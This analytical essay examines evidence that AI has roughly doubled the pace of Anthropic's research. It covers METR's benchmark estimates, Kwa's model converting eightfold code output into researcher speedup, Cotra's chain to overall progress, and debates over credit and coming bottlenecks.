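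METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

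The estimate is the ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one, so both matter equally. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. If its true earlier pace was a quarter faster than the scores indicate, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.5. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the gap could arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

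Most of the METR team concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. They based this on the index and other evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

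Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

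### Why well-specified tasks may be a special case

All of these estimates concern tasks with a clear answer. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark cited in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. But the task leaves out much of research, because someone else has already chosen the question, designed the comparison and established that there is a result to reproduce.

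Developers can train models directly on tasks that a program can score, so unscored skills such as choosing a question or noticing a confound may lag behind, as they did in the whole-project trials.

Another reason for caution is that raising a benchmark score is itself a well-specified task. A researcher trying to improve a model's AECI score can run an experiment, read the result and try again, and agents help most with this kind of research. A laboratory could therefore double its pace on the index while its work on problems without a score sped up much less. The index might also miss some progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

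### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if they produce eight times as much code. His simplest model is

Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

Here *Y* is a researcher's useful output, *N* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of everything else (thinking, reading results, writing), and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets *β* to one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. He also assumes that AI does not speed up anything except coding, so *O* stays the same. If code output rises by a factor *M*, the researcher's speedup is

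U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The speedup depends heavily on *β*, the share of the time that coding took. It is exactly 2 if that share was a third, and 4.3 if it was 70%.

This model fixes the elasticity of substitution *σ* between code and other work at 1. Kwa's more general version lets *σ* vary and lets researchers move their time to where it is most useful. He then works out how much more productive each hour of coding must have become to produce eight times the code.

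| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimated research speedup barely depends on how well code substitutes for thought, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding, so producing eight times as much code means that coding became enormously faster per hour, which frees a lot of time for thinking. If code is a good substitute, researchers now code nearly all day, and a modest hourly speedup is enough to produce that much code. The balance is partly luck, since the effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold and less well at multiples far from that.

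At *σ* = 0, when research needs code and thought in fixed proportions, the general version becomes Amdahl's law. Code output could not then have doubled, however fast the agents were, because researchers would have had no use for more. (The formula for labour and compute gave the same law at *σ* = 0.5, because a laboratory can't turn GPUs into people the way a researcher can turn coding time into thinking time.) Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence against fixed proportions. A sceptic could instead assume fixed proportions and conclude that at least three quarters of the new code is useless.

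### How much of the code is useful

The calculation counts a line of AI-written code as equal to a line a person wrote before 2025, but Kwa gives several reasons the AI-written line may be worth less.

AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa assumes the speedup on important code is only the cube root of the speedup on unimportant code. This assumption lowers the researcher's gain to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of the old coding was unimportant.

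AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the researcher's gain to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise, because output per person has more than tripled since late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and the newer models did not seem much wordier.

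People are also tempted to write more code when it takes little effort. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redo of a project's statistics as a single sanity check. He argues that such work must have some value. If AI speeds it up less than 25-fold and people still choose to do it, then work that would have taken an hour without AI must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of their core work. But this assumes that they spend their time sensibly, and some may write code because it has become fun.

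These discounts multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has no value, the eightfold rise falls to 2.7-fold, and the researcher's speedup is 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In March, the median answer to a company survey had been 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the problem that people count low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) therefore asked about value and speed separately in its own survey. People can also misjudge speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought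 AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That experiment is a good reason not to rely much on polls, although its tools were older and its users less practised.

### From a faster researcher to faster progress

Faster researchers still need GPUs, so research speeds up less than they do. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times as fast make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take researchers who are 3.5 times as fast.

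Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and that faster researchers help only with the algorithms. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, and training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, so the required speedup in researchers' work is the square of the speedup in algorithms.

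Applying her assumptions to Kwa's result gives this chain:

| Quantity | Multiple of its old rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 | Anthropic's count |
| Researcher's speed | 2.8 | Coding took half the time, and new code is as useful as old |
| Improvement of algorithms | 1.7 | Labour and experiment compute matter equally |
| Overall progress | 1.3 to 1.5 | Algorithms used to supply half to two thirds of progress |

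Most of the eightfold increase disappears because, at each step, the part that sped up has to combine with something that did not. The model doesn't show which of the four difficulties accounts for the loss, because it treats everything apart from coding and compute as a single category of human work.

The calculation can also be done in reverse, from the rate of progress to the speed of researchers. For progress to reach 1.9 times its old rate, researchers would have to be between 5.5 and 8 times as fast, far more than Kwa infers from the code. AI must then have helped with design and analysis too, or something other than AI contributed. But the benchmark figure is uncertain, and if the true one is the 1.4 that METR found with all developers' models, researchers would need to be only 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast, which faster coding alone would be enough to explain.

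Cotra prefers the higher figure. She puts the necessary speedup at 4 to 9 times at first and perhaps 10 today, since faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. She notes that this is close to the 12 in the staff polls. But she derives her number by assuming that AI caused the doubling, so the number isn't evidence that it did.

### Dividing the credit

Three other things could have sped up Anthropic's progress: larger training runs, more staff and more compute for experiments.

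Lorica reports that METR is confident training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. This counts against the suspicion that one unusually large model, Mythos, caused a single jump after which progress would return to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could be explained by such a jump. But he thinks the newer unreleased models rule out that explanation, because their scores follow the faster trend.

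Hiring may explain some of the speedup, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guesses about 80% by October 2026, with other factors playing a large role in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now run at about 1.2 times the old rate.

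Kwa estimates that research compute grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6. But compute was already growing before AI wrote much code, and laboratories needed that growth to keep finding improvements as the easy ones ran out, so it could explain an acceleration in research only if it began growing faster. METR's finding about training compute does not show whether that happened, because a laboratory can shift GPUs from final training to experiments.

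Even with perfect data, we could not cleanly divide the credit for a speedup between AI and compute. Suppose a laboratory gets four times the labour from AI and four times the experiment compute, and the two matter equally. Its pace rises fourfold. Without the AI it would have risen only twofold, so AI appears responsible for two thirds of the gain. The same calculation gives two thirds for the extra compute. Both estimates can be right, since each compares the actual pace with the pace without one of the inputs, but they add up to more than the whole gain.

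### Is a bottleneck coming?

Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as a sign that nothing obvious stands in the way of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without needing people. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, and he cites a forecast based on Anthropic's index that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks, which leaves outsiders with METR's conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it.

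O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, accepts that the tools bring practical gains but expects the bottleneck to move to hardware and checking results. Schulman's explanation is that the models have weaker judgement and trouble checking their own work.

The past year's evidence does not clearly favour any of them. A doubling is more than many informed people expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But a laboratory would also see a doubling if faster coding let it clear a backlog of small experiments that nobody had found time to write. Once the backlog ran out, the pace would level off even if the amount of code kept growing.

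The next doubling of code would be more informative. If Anthropic's code output per contributor rises from 8 to 16 times its old level and AI helps with nothing else, the chain above predicts that overall progress will rise only from 1.3–1.5 to 1.5–1.7 times its old rate. If progress instead reaches three or four times its old rate without a surge in compute or staff, AI must have taken over much of the work people now do between writing the code and reading the result.

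Laboratories could learn more from the number of improvements that enter the main training run per GPU-hour of experiments, a figure they have and outsiders don't. If O'Shei is right, agents will keep the GPUs busy, but this yield will stay flat or fall as the easy ideas run out. If agents are getting better at choosing experiments, the yield will rise even with a fixed number of GPUs. To test Schulman's explanation, a laboratory could let agents choose half of the experiments and people the other half, give both halves the same compute, and have a separate team retest the successful ones with new seeds. If the experiments chosen by people produce more improvements that survive the retest, judgement is still a bottleneck.
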